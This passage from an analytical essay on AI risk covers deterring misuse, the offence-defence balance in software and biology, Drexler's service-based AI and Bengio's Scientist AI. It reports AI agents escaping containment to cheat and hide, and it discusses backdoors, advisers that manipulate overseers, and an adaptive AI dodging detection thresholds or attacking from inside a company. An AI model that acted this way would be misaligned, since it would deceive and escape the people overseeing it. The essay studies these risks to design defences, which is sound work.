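### What could bind the controller

A company looks easier to deter than a hacker because it has a known address, executives who fear prison and investors who fear lawsuits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend clear liability for harm caused by AI and mandatory risk assessments by outsiders with comprehensive access to the system. Companies would also have to submit safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These measures could help with misalignment as well as misuse. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum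 and Dung expect social measures to have more influence on misuse than on a sudden takeover by a misaligned AI, because people who misuse a system still respond to monitoring and constraints.

But the threat of prosecution weakens if the crime is to seize control of the state. A successful plotter would control the courts, so only a failed one could expect punishment. If the chance of success is *s*, deterrence requires

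*(1 − s) × penalty > s × gain*

If a plot has a 10% chance of success, a penalty for failure larger than one-ninth of the gain is enough to deter it. At 90%, the penalty must be more than nine times the gain, and there may be no penalty that large for someone who wants absolute power. Hendrycks and colleagues chose preemption over retaliation for a similar reason. Checks on an operator therefore have to make the attempt likely to fail.

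One way to deter operators from misusing a powerful model is to divide control over it. A law could require people from two separate organisations to approve any retraining, and an outside body could keep the records of what the operator asked the model to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that GPT-4 resisted harmful requests even from its designers. Designers who can retrain a model can remove that resistance, but if they needed somebody else's approval to retrain it, its refusals could constrain them too.

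Inspectors would also have to examine how the operator trained the model, because a test of the finished model could miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that later gives control to whoever planted it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that even a very capable AI might not know it had one. They want companies to publish enough about their training for outsiders to judge how the companies balance their own interests against those of users and the public. They also want well-funded academic researchers who do not depend on the companies' money.

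Publishing a model's weights would keep its developer from having sole control of it, but would also give it to every other potential misuser. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are unsure whether this would reduce the overall risk. They are more confident about slowing the race between companies and between states, because competition encourages everyone to neglect safeguards.

Governments are harder to constrain than companies. A government that runs a powerful AI can change the law, appoint the inspectors and order a company to hand over its approval keys. Independent courts and legislatures can still stop it if the police and army obey them, but a government that replaced enough police and soldiers with machines would no longer need their cooperation.

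## Defences for when controls fail

Some attackers will get past access rules, and some do not fear punishment, so societies also need ways to limit the damage. Their cost depends on the offence-defence balance, which strategists often express as a ratio of spending. If an invader needs $3 million worth of forces to beat an army that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this ratio implies $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. They argue that the balance can change even when both sides increase their spending by the same proportion.

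### What happens when both sides spend more

A country that can afford to wall off only half its border gets little protection, because an invader can go around the wall. With twice the money, it could wall off the whole border and get much more than twice the protection. France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts, did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defenders would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

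Their model of software works in a similar way. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker has discovered and the defenders have not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, with each side searching at random. The attackers can then expect

*zero-days = A × (N − D) / N*

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defenders miss | Expected zero-days |
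|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws, the extra effort favours attackers at first and defenders later. When both search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives attackers more to use. Once defenders have found most of the flaws, few are left that only attackers know about.

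Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern when a fully defended point can withstand attack and defenders can eventually cover every point. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors would get in one another's way before there were enough to cover every point. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, then on average two of ten missiles get past ten interceptors, and 20 of 100 get past 100 interceptors.

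AI makes it much easier for both sides to search for flaws, which could help either one. But if they use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, which favours defenders. If both sides found the same five flaws in the example, the attackers would have no zero-days instead of 2.5. Attackers who depend on open-weight models about six months behind the best closed ones may often find flaws that defenders already know about.

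But the formula counts a flaw as fixed once defenders find it. If defenders find eight flaws and have repaired only two, attackers who also find eight can expect to be able to use 6.4 of them, four times the number in the table. Similarly, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that "trailing-edge" organisations, which lag behind in security, will not benefit from defenders' long-run advantage if they do not invest.

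Heavy investment in defence might not be enough either. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which offensive AI strengthens attacks and also makes defensive AI less effective. The second effect is zero without defensive AI and grows as defenders rely on it more. For example, a filter that catches fraudulent emails by their clumsy English becomes less effective once criminals use AI to write fluent ones. The model does not establish how large this effect is in practice, but it is a reason to doubt that defence always wins in the end.

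### Programmes for tilting the balance

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to shift the balance between attack and defence by choosing which technologies to build. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he calls this philosophy "d/acc", where "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy, among other things, and "acc" for acceleration. He would speed up technologies that make people harder to harm, particularly those that do not require a powerful central authority. His model is Switzerland, where mountains make invasion difficult and help a country with a weak central government survive. Vaccines, secure phones and clean indoor air would provide similar protection.

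Buterin values decentralisation because the authority that protects everyone can itself become the danger. He therefore rejects the monitored "freedom tags" in Bostrom's scenario. He also argues that good defences reduce the need for coercion. For example, if people can get a vaccine quickly, a government has less reason to punish those who spread a disease.

The objection Buterin found most compelling is that superintelligence may be only a few years away, which would be too soon for societies to wait for better ventilation and safer software. His first answer, in his update *d/acc* (2025), is legal liability. He would consider extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks during a catastrophic attack, which would give every owner a reason to secure their machines. If liability were not enough, he would require industrial AI chips to stop working unless three international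 bodies signed a renewal every week. These bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two by refusing to sign. This requirement is a control on AI rather than a defence, and it gives a few institutions a great deal of power. Buterin accepts it to gain time to build defences.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, starting from the weakness of controls. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a government trying to control every developer of a given capability would have to supervise smaller and smaller groups, and eventually perhaps individuals. They therefore ask how to reduce harm if the capability spreads anyway, much as a coastal city builds flood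 barriers while others try to cut emissions.

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying its effects. A company worried about fraudulent emails to its staff could make their contact details harder to find. It could also train staff to recognise such emails and let only a few employees open its most sensitive files. It could plant false documents on its servers so that an intruder would not know which to believe. For an electricity grid, remedies include spare capacity and a plan for rapid repairs. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and do not claim that any particular one works.

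Both programmes face the problem that research on defence can help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI built for defence may speed up offence, and that the effect on the balance between the two can be hard to predict. Air filters are a safer investment than flaw-finding programs because they are almost useless to an attacker.

### From a software flaw to an installed repair

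After someone finds a software flaw, a researcher reproduces it and judges how serious it is, and the software's maintainers write a repair, called a patch. The flaw remains dangerous until every organisation that uses the software has installed the patch.

AI has made finding software flaws much faster. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on its programme for defenders, describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical.

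Repair was much slower. Maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic expected the number of patches to rise, because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public and most of that time remained. It also thought its count had left out some patches.

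In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier calls the data "fishy" and objects that the company would not release details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but outsiders cannot check its totals. Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI Metric*, cites a later count by the security company VulnCheck, which lists 26,153 findings, 2,096 reports to maintainers and 202 flaws marked as fixed, just under 10% of those reported. These figures cannot be compared directly with those from May, which covered only serious flaws, but they show no sign that maintainers are catching up.

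Organisations that repair their own code can fix flaws faster because their staff know the code and can change it without waiting for a volunteer. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of another Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

A patch still protects nobody until users install it. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median fix time of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days for other flaws. The data date from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, so both attackers and defenders may have sped up since.

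The number of patches has grown. Hendrix and Faler (2026) write in *Bugmageddon?* that the year's publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in its July release, a record at the time, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which suggests that hurried patches were breaking systems. A bank can reduce the risk of shutting down its own systems by testing each patch carefully, but the flaw then stays open for longer.

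Attackers have so far exploited few of these discoveries. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping people research flaws more than exploit them. That was before open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview, and a count of known attacks misses any that nobody noticed. By September, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) adds that the flaws AI finds are more likely to let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer.

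Some protections do not depend on a patch arriving in time. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, detailed logs and logins that require more than a password. Developers can also use AI to search new code for flaws before they release it, when fixing them doesn't require the slow work of getting a patch to every user.

### Replacing a weakened code

A software patch cannot fix an encryption key that has become too short. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of factoring. A user publishes a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes, and anyone who works out the primes can read the user's messages or forge the user's signature. Researchers measure progress by factoring published challenge numbers. The record stood at 829 bits (about 250 decimal digits) from 2020 until September 2026, when researchers factored the 896-bit RSA-896.

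With the best published method, factoring a 1,024-bit number is estimated to take roughly 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. That is a small margin against an attacker with many more computers, but a 2,048-bit number is estimated to take about a billion times as much work as a 1,024-bit one. Longer encryption keys require only a little extra computing from their users, so defenders have a strong advantage unless somebody finds a much faster method.

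Only people who have replaced their old keys have that advantage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology told federal agencies to stop signing with 1,024-bit keys after 2013, so defenders have had more than a decade's notice. The keys still in use are probably in old equipment that is hard to update or that its owners have forgotten. A new key also doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper recorded while the old one was in use. People who need to keep secrets for a long time therefore have to replace a key well before anyone can break it.

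### From the first infection to a vaccine

In biology, the defender's delay matters even more because the attack grows by itself. If the number of infections doubles every five days, the outbreak grows by a factor of

*2^(days ÷ 5)*

An outbreak that doubles every five days is 64 times its original size by day 30 and 4,096 times by day 60. If an attacker began by infecting 100 people, officials who detected the virus on day 30 would face 6,400 infections. If they didn't detect it until day 60, they would face about 410,000, far too many to trace one by one.

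Buterin's essays describe several ways to detect an outbreak early, such as testing wastewater, analysing public reports and making cheap rapid tests. Testing wastewater is useful because infected people can shed a virus before they see a doctor. But a laboratory that tests only for known germs will miss a new one, so laboratories would also have to look for unfamiliar genetic sequences that are becoming more common.

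Once scientists have a virus's genetic sequence, designing a vaccine can be quick. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public. American regulators did not authorise it until December. In between, Moderna had to show that the vaccine was safe and effective, and build up production. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days of those eleven months.

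Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that friendly superintelligent AI might not protect people from a hostile one, because defences can take too long to deploy. The hostile system could prepare in secret and then release a lethal, highly contagious virus. Even with superintelligent help, people might need months or years to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, and many could die in the meantime. The attacker could also use that time to release more viruses.

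A delay in producing a vaccine is very harmful when infections keep doubling. Suppose infections double every five days, officials detect the virus on day 30, and a vaccine is ready 100 days later. Infections would double 20 more times in those 100 days, growing roughly a millionfold. A real epidemic would slow before then as it ran out of people to infect, but the vaccine would arrive after most of the damage.

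Manufacturers could shorten the wait by testing a general vaccine design in advance and changing only the part that matches the new virus, as they already do for seasonal flu. Buterin wants people around the world to have locally made vaccines or other preventives within a month of a pandemic starting. But a month leaves little time to discover rare side effects, and a fault in a vaccine given to billions of people would itself be a disaster. Intelligence can improve the design of trials and factories, but trials must still wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond.

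### Slowing the spread without a vaccine

The best reply to Bengio and colleagues is to rely less on vaccines. If clean air and masks stretched the doubling time from five days to ten, the outbreak would double ten times rather than 20 during the same 100-day wait, growing about a thousandfold instead of a millionfold.

Enough protection can stop the growth. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If air filtration halves that, and masks and staying at home cut the remainder by 40%, each person infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others, and the epidemic shrinks. Buterin imagines this happening in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers beep when they detect the new virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Simulations suggest the disease could once have been five times worse than Covid,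 but it disappears within two months.

The story is fiction, and nobody has tested the whole system, but each part would work against many viruses. A filter can trap a virus that nobody has identified, and it still works if the attacker releases another. Far-UVC lamps, which Buterin's essay also lists, use a form of ultraviolet light to inactivate germs in occupied rooms. Such measures protect against repeated releases better than vaccines can, because each new virus may need its own vaccine.

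Factories could not suddenly make masks for everyone in the first weeks of an attack, but a government could stockpile enough reusable ones for the people who run hospitals, power stations and food supplies. Keeping those services going would prevent many deaths from causes other than the virus. The masks have to be in the right places before the attack, and someone has to replace them as they age.

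These defences have already been designed, but like software patches, they are slow to install because millions of separate owners have to pay for them and maintain them. Air filters also do little against diseases that spread through insects or food, or that attack crops. DNA synthesis screening would still be worthwhile because it can prevent an outbreak from starting.

### Which domains favour defence

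Software probably favours defence in the long run. A finished program has a limited number of flaws, one patch can protect every copy, and its developers can check it for flaws before anyone else sees it. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that this requires defenders to find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. Until then, attackers have the advantage over organisations that patch slowly, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that many organisations do.

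The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Defenders may fail to find a cure even with a better AI model than the attacker's. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that cannot easily find a treatment for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker one.

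Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, but their conditions help explain why defence against them is difficult. Defenders cannot prepare a vaccine for every possible virus, so they can never close every gap. But germs reach people by far fewer routes. Nineteenth-century engineers defeated cholera in many cities by cleaning the water, which also protected people from other waterborne diseases. Cleaning indoor air might do the same for airborne ones. If biology can be made to favour defence, protecting these routes looks more promising than preparing for one virus at a time.

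### An adversary that adapts

Many of these defences work equally well against a person and a runaway AI. A filter traps a virus regardless of who released it, and a 2,048-bit key is equally hard to factor whatever the attacker's motives. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that societies can use the same defences against misuse and misalignment.

The margins would be smaller against an autonomous system, though. A human criminal may take weeks to notice that a company has not installed a patch, while an autonomous system could check continuously and attack many companies at once. Moody's considers AI agents already capable of compromising systems within days, whereas fixing half of the flaws under attack takes 87 days. Its evidence comes partly from developers' own tests, and it knew of no criminal campaign on that scale. An AI also cannot catch the virus it releases, so it lacks one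 of the reasons people have for not using biological weapons. Threats of retaliation may not deter it either.

Defences that rely on recognising an attacker's habits are the most likely to fail, because a capable attacker can change its habits. An attacker that learned how many infections it takes to trigger a wastewater alarm could release small amounts of a virus in many cities at once. Defenders can vary their methods and keep some secret, but a fixed barrier such as a filter gives the attacker less to learn.

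A misaligned AI may also start inside the defences. An agent that maintains a company's software already has the passwords and might also write the patches, so protection against outsiders does not help. The company would have to limit what the agent can reach, keep records the agent cannot alter and have someone else check its changes.

Attacks that move faster than people can respond create pressure to automate the defence. An agent that isolates computers and installs patches on its own would be quicker than any security team. But like the active shields proposed for molecular manufacturing, it would need a reliable rule for what counts as an attack. If it mistook a hospital's emergency traffic for an intrusion and disconnected the network, it could do as much harm as a real intrusion.

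## Building capable systems that have no goals

Defending against an attacker that adapts takes a lot of resources, so it would help if the most capable AI systems had no goals that could turn them into attackers. The optimistic claim also assumes that people can get the capabilities they want without building agents. Drexler would split large jobs among many AI systems with limited tasks and leave the overall direction to people. Bengio would build one predictor that can answer questions about almost anything, and train it without ever rewarding it for the effects of its answers.

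### Intelligence as a collection of services

In Comprehensive AI Services, Drexler's 2019 model, general intelligence belongs to a collection of systems as a whole. Each system provides a service, meaning it performs a certain kind of task on request. One of his main examples is language translation. A program that knew a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology would translate better than one that didn't, but it would still turn one text into another and stop.

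The tasks are bounded, with limits on time, resources and scope. "Translate this contract within a minute" is bounded, whereas "Improve relations between these two companies" has no natural end, and more money, staff or influence would always help. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Drexler points out that this allows a brilliant system to have very small goals, although people usually cite the thesis as a warning that such a system could have terrible ones.

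Drexler argues that stronger optimisation, which safety researchers often worry makes a system more dangerous, can also narrow what it does, much as optimising a car for racing leaves it unable to carry a busload of passengers. If developers score a translator on quality minus penalties for computing use and side effects, a version that uses 5% of its computing for something other than translation gets a lower score. But the argument depends on how well the scoring detects unwanted behaviour. Dangerous behaviour that used little computing and rarely appeared in tests would barely lower the score.

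AI development can itself be a set of services. One system interprets what a customer wants, another suggests designs, and others build the product, test it, monitor it in use and collect feedback for the next version. As developers automate more of these steps, AI can improve faster and faster without any system rewriting itself. A translator built this way does not need the ability to build other AI systems, and it stays the same after release, so its makers can test it thoroughly beforehand. The process can also produce agents, such as self-driving cars, for customers who want them, but it does not need an agent to run it.

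### A cancer drug, step by step

Drexler applies the model to Soares's example of a system told to cure cancer and argues that no single system needs that goal. The table shows how a hypothetical drug would move through the kinds of services and human oversight he describes.

| Stage | What AI services do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a project | Some propose research programmes and forecast their costs and benefits, while others look for flaws | Funders choose a programme |
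| Defining the aim | One asks what the drug should do and which side effects are acceptable, then writes a technical specification | Doctors and patients' groups correct and approve it |
| Designing the drug | Some generate and simulate molecules, score them and save useful designs | Chemists choose which molecules to make |
| Laboratory work | Some run experiments with robots, and others analyse the results | An ethics committee decides on any animal tests |
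| Clinical trials | Some plan the trial and watch for side effects | Regulators permit the trial, and volunteers consent |
| Treatment | One explains the likely benefits and risks to each patient | Regulators approve the drug, and patients choose with their doctors |
| Upgrades | Some use the results to build better design tools | Managers decide whether to install them |

Laws and institutional rules already require people to make many of the decisions in the right-hand column, typically including oversight of research spending, experiments on living subjects and the use of treatments. Drexler therefore treats oversight as part of the task, and suggests using AI to make it better informed. For example, one service could describe the likely consequences of each research proposal for people. Another, trained on news, fiction, law and philosophy, could predict which of those consequences people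 would disapprove of and flag them.

No service in the table needs a definition of human welfare. If the scoring rule for molecules left out toxicity, the doctors might notice the omission when they read the specification, the disapproval model might flag it, or the laboratory tests might reveal it. A plan to kidnap test subjects would go ahead only if a trial planner proposed it, several critics missed it and a regulator allowed it. But all of these checks could miss a side effect that took 20 years to appear.

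The people in the right-hand column also depend on AI for most of what they know, so an adviser that misled them could control the project without making any of its decisions. Drexler would prevent this by changing what developers reward. Suppose programme A would save 1,000 lives and programme B would save 500, but funders who read honest descriptions have a 20% chance of choosing A and a 60% chance of choosing B. The table shows the adviser's score under each method.

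| Advice | Scored on lives actually saved | Scored on lives saved if funders follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest case for A | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest case for B | 0.6 × 500 = 300 | 500 |
| Exaggerated case for A, with a 70% chance of acceptance | 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 | 1,000 |

Scoring an AI adviser on actual results rewards exaggeration, because its advice affects those results only if people accept it. Scoring the advice on what would happen if people followed it removes this reason to manipulate them. The adviser could still be wrong about what its advice would achieve, such as how many lives it would save, and companies competing for customers might prefer one scored on actual results because it is more persuasive.

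### Whether the services add up to an agent

Even if each service has a small task, the whole collection might act as a single agent. Drexler says that discussions of AI safety have widely assumed this, partly because of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem shows that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some score, called a utility function. This can seem to imply that any well-designed system must be pursuing a goal in the world.

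Drexler replies that the conditions are very easy to meet. A program that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once. Nor does a group of rational agents need to have a utility function. For example, suppose three services rank plans A, B and C:

- the first prefers A to B to C
- the second prefers B to C to A
- the third prefers C to A to B

Three services might rank three options in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. If they vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No utility function fits those results, because A would have to score higher than itself. So a collection of services need not have a single goal, though it could still behave erratically.

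His other, more practical reply is that someone who uses several services can ask one to criticise another's work, which is impossible with a single agent. If each critic independently misses 10% of harmful proposals, three critics will all miss the same proposal only 0.1% of the time. But three copies of the same language model might all miss the same 10%. Developers would therefore need to make the critics different and prevent them from coordinating.

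The objection is much stronger if people no longer fill the roles in the right-hand column of the drug table. A company could leave each service unchanged but replace the funders, chemists and managers with a program that always chooses whichever next step seems most likely to cure cancer. By the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, the whole system would then be an agent, because it would change its plans if its actions had different effects. Dividing the work among services therefore makes it easier for people to stay in charge but does not guarantee that they will.

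Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a fully general agent, and that agent-like behaviour might also emerge unintentionally. He expects that by then people would have equally advanced services for advice and security, with far more resources than the agent. The safety of his model therefore depends partly on people having installed these defences in time.

Large language models changed some of Drexler's views. He had expected many specialised systems, but developers train one general model and adapt it to different tasks with further training or instructions. He thinks the services model still describes how people use language models, since a single one can translate a letter, write code or answer a medical question. He is also reassured that language models acquired broad knowledge mostly by learning from text, without having to pursue goals in the world.

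But a language model can play the part of an agent with almost any goal. Drexler now thinks general agents may be easier to build than he expected, and that people will probably build them. He also concedes that language models weaken his argument that a single general system would be more complicated than a set of services. He still knows of no persuasive case that one powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a group of systems with limited tasks.

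The 2019 report also has a plan for developers who cannot trust their most capable system. Drexler would have many such systems compete to write the shortest program that can learn a wide range of tasks, such as translation and theorem proving. A program that contained facts about people, or plans for dealing with them, would be longer, so it would lose. The winner could learn almost anything but would know very little at first. However, today's models get much of their ability from human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals. A short learning program trained on the same text in the same way could pick up those goals again.

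### From text to statements

Bengio's design, Scientist AI, changes both the training text and how a system learns from it. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025 to speed up research, check the actions of AI agents, and help people build smarter systems more safely. The need for it has become more obvious since then. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection.

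The main component is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the output might be 0.05. A language model, by contrast, initially calculates the probability of the next word in a text. It therefore learns to treat a false rumour as a likely continuation if many websites repeat it, and to continue stories in which characters lie to avoid being switched off.

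To prevent this, a process called contextualisation rewrites the training data before the Predictor learns from it. Direct measurements, proven results and the outputs of computer programs become factual statements. Almost everything else becomes a record of who said what, where and when. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a claim on the Flat Earth Society's website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The dataset would record that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true, and the Predictor would have to infer from all the evidence whether the Earth is accelerating upwards. Contextualisation also turns text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", into a statement that can be either, such as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'".

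The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that result from starting with initial beliefs and updating them on all the data:

*P_n(statement) = P_0(statement | D_n)*

Here *P_0* is the prior, or initial beliefs, *D_n* is a dataset of *n* records, and the vertical bar means "given". For example, suppose the prior probability that a new drug works is 20%, and its manufacturer announces that it does. If manufacturers announce this for 90% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that do not, the probability rises only to

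*(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%*

Suppose an independent trial would report success for 80% of working drugs and 5% of others. If it then reports success, the probability that the drug works rises to about 86%. The trial is much stronger evidence than the announcement because it would probably have failed if the drug did not work.

The actual prior would cover an enormous number of possible causal models (descriptions of what causes what) and favour the shorter ones. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over all of them, so a neural network approximates it. The network's training objective, or loss, measures how far its answers are from the posterior and is zero only if they match exactly. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect Scientist AI to become both safer and more accurate with more computing power. This safety gain is limited to the system's own reliability, and a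 more accurate Predictor would also be more useful to a poisoner.

### The Explainer

Another component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that could help answer a question. If a doctor asks whether a patient will recover on antibiotics, it might propose "the infection is bacterial". The Predictor could put the probability of this at 70%, and the probability of recovery at 90% if it is true and 40% if it is false. The combined answer is

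*0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%*

The doctor can see the explanation and dispute it. In practice, the system would sample several sets of explanations and average the results. Bengio and colleagues compare this to working through a problem slowly instead of answering by intuition. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer could propose a proof outline, and the Predictor would check it.

The Explainer is also used in training. Whenever a record reports that somebody made a claim, the Explainer must include among the possible explanations that the claim is true. This trains the Predictor to judge whether "the drug works" is true, even in fields where the dataset consists almost entirely of what people said. Without this training, the Predictor might treat a question about the drug as a question about what people usually say.

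### What the training forbids

Rewriting the data is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating people's goals, but training could still give it goals of its own. Consequence-invariant training is supposed to prevent this by barring developers from rewarding, penalising or selecting a Predictor based on what happens after people see its answers.

The rule applies even if the consequences are good. Suppose a health agency has two versions of the Predictor that fit the dataset equally well. It tries each in a different city for a winter, and the city with version A has fewer flu deaths. The agency must not choose version A for that reason. If it kept making such choices, it would tend to select versions whose forecasts frightened people into getting vaccinated, whether or not they were accurate. The agency may still add the number of deaths to the data for a later training run, and it may ask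 the Predictor what effect a forecast would have.

Bengio and colleagues also define the rule mathematically. They swap two futures that the past gives no reason to tell apart, such as a coin landing heads or tails. If the swap would change how training treats a Predictor, then training favours one of the futures.

In one example, a counter moves left or right at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. A Predictor could push the counter to +10 by forecasting "right" whenever it was below 10 and "left" whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant Predictor could not do this, because it would have to treat +10 and −10 as mirror images. It could still push the counter towards zero, which is its own mirror image, so consequence invariance does not prevent all steering.

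The mathematical version applies to the training process because an imperfect Predictor may make lopsided errors by accident. It is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and exactly how it relates to the practical rule is still an open question. However, Bengio and colleagues argue that training which rewards preferred futures would violate both.

### Withholding dangerous answers

An honest answer can still be dangerous. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor calculates a 55% chance that it would. Before releasing that number, the scaffold that runs the Predictor uses it to estimate the chance of a designated harm if the user gets the answer and if they get none. The chance of harm with the answer is 30%, which is too high, so the user receives only "noprediction".

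The guardrail compares the two cases by their log-odds, defined as log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds from about −4.6 to −0.8, an increase of 3.7. The scaffold withholds any answer that raises the log-odds by a chosen threshold or more. This step depends on consequences, but it happens in code that people write and can inspect, and people choose which harms count.

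Comparing each answer with silence assumes that silence is safe, but it may not be in an emergency, such as when a hospital needs to know whether two drugs interact badly. Small risks can also add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of an attack by 0.005 and the increases added, the total would be 5, making the odds about 148 times as high. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would allow all of those answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment, and they acknowledge that keeping each answer below the threshold does not guarantee staying below that limit.

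### The safety bound

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that consistently underestimated harm could defeat it. The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the chance that training produces one that is dangerous. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm above the limit for the whole deployment, compared with never answering. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

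*probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell*

The paper groups all possible Predictors by loss into bands, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior. *R_shell* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. *C_bad* is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of a band.

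If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times as common, the bound is

*100 × 0.000000001 = 0.0000001*

or one in ten million. If training can make them 100 million times as common, the bound is 10%. The initial rarity is the same in both cases, so rarity alone does not make the system safe.

The proof is short. The overall chance of a dangerous Predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the chance that training ends in a band multiplied by the dangerous share of that band. No share can exceed *C_bad* × *R_shell*, and the chances of ending in each band add up to 1, so the total cannot exceed *C_bad* × *R_shell*. The difficult part is showing that *C_bad* and *R_shell* are small.

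### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues argue that *R_shell* should be small because causing a complicated harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users. To allow this, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 important messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

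*0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000*

This calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the result is tiny almost entirely because the calculation treats the errors as independent. A Predictor that did not recognise emotional dependence as harmful could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one Predictor in 1,000 had that flaw, *R_shell* would be at least 0.001. With a *C_bad* of 100, the bound would be 10%.

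An appendix deals with this by splitting the bound for a single band into four parts:

*probability of a dangerous Predictor in the band ≤ exp(K + K₀ + log N − d × Ψ)*

*K* measures how much training happens to favour dangerous Predictors, and *K₀* measures how much the random starting point favours them. *N* is the number of patterns of error that would cause the harm. *d* is roughly the number of independent ways in which Predictors in the band can differ, and *Ψ* measures how strongly each of these differences makes a harmful pattern less likely.

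If *d* is a million, *Ψ* is 0.001 and the first three terms add up to 50, the bound is exp(−950), which is practically zero. If *Ψ* is only 0.00004, the exponent is +10 and the bound is useless, because a probability can't exceed 1. *Ψ* could be that small if the harmful errors lay in directions where Predictors vary a lot without much change in their loss. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and nobody has measured *Ψ* for a real system.

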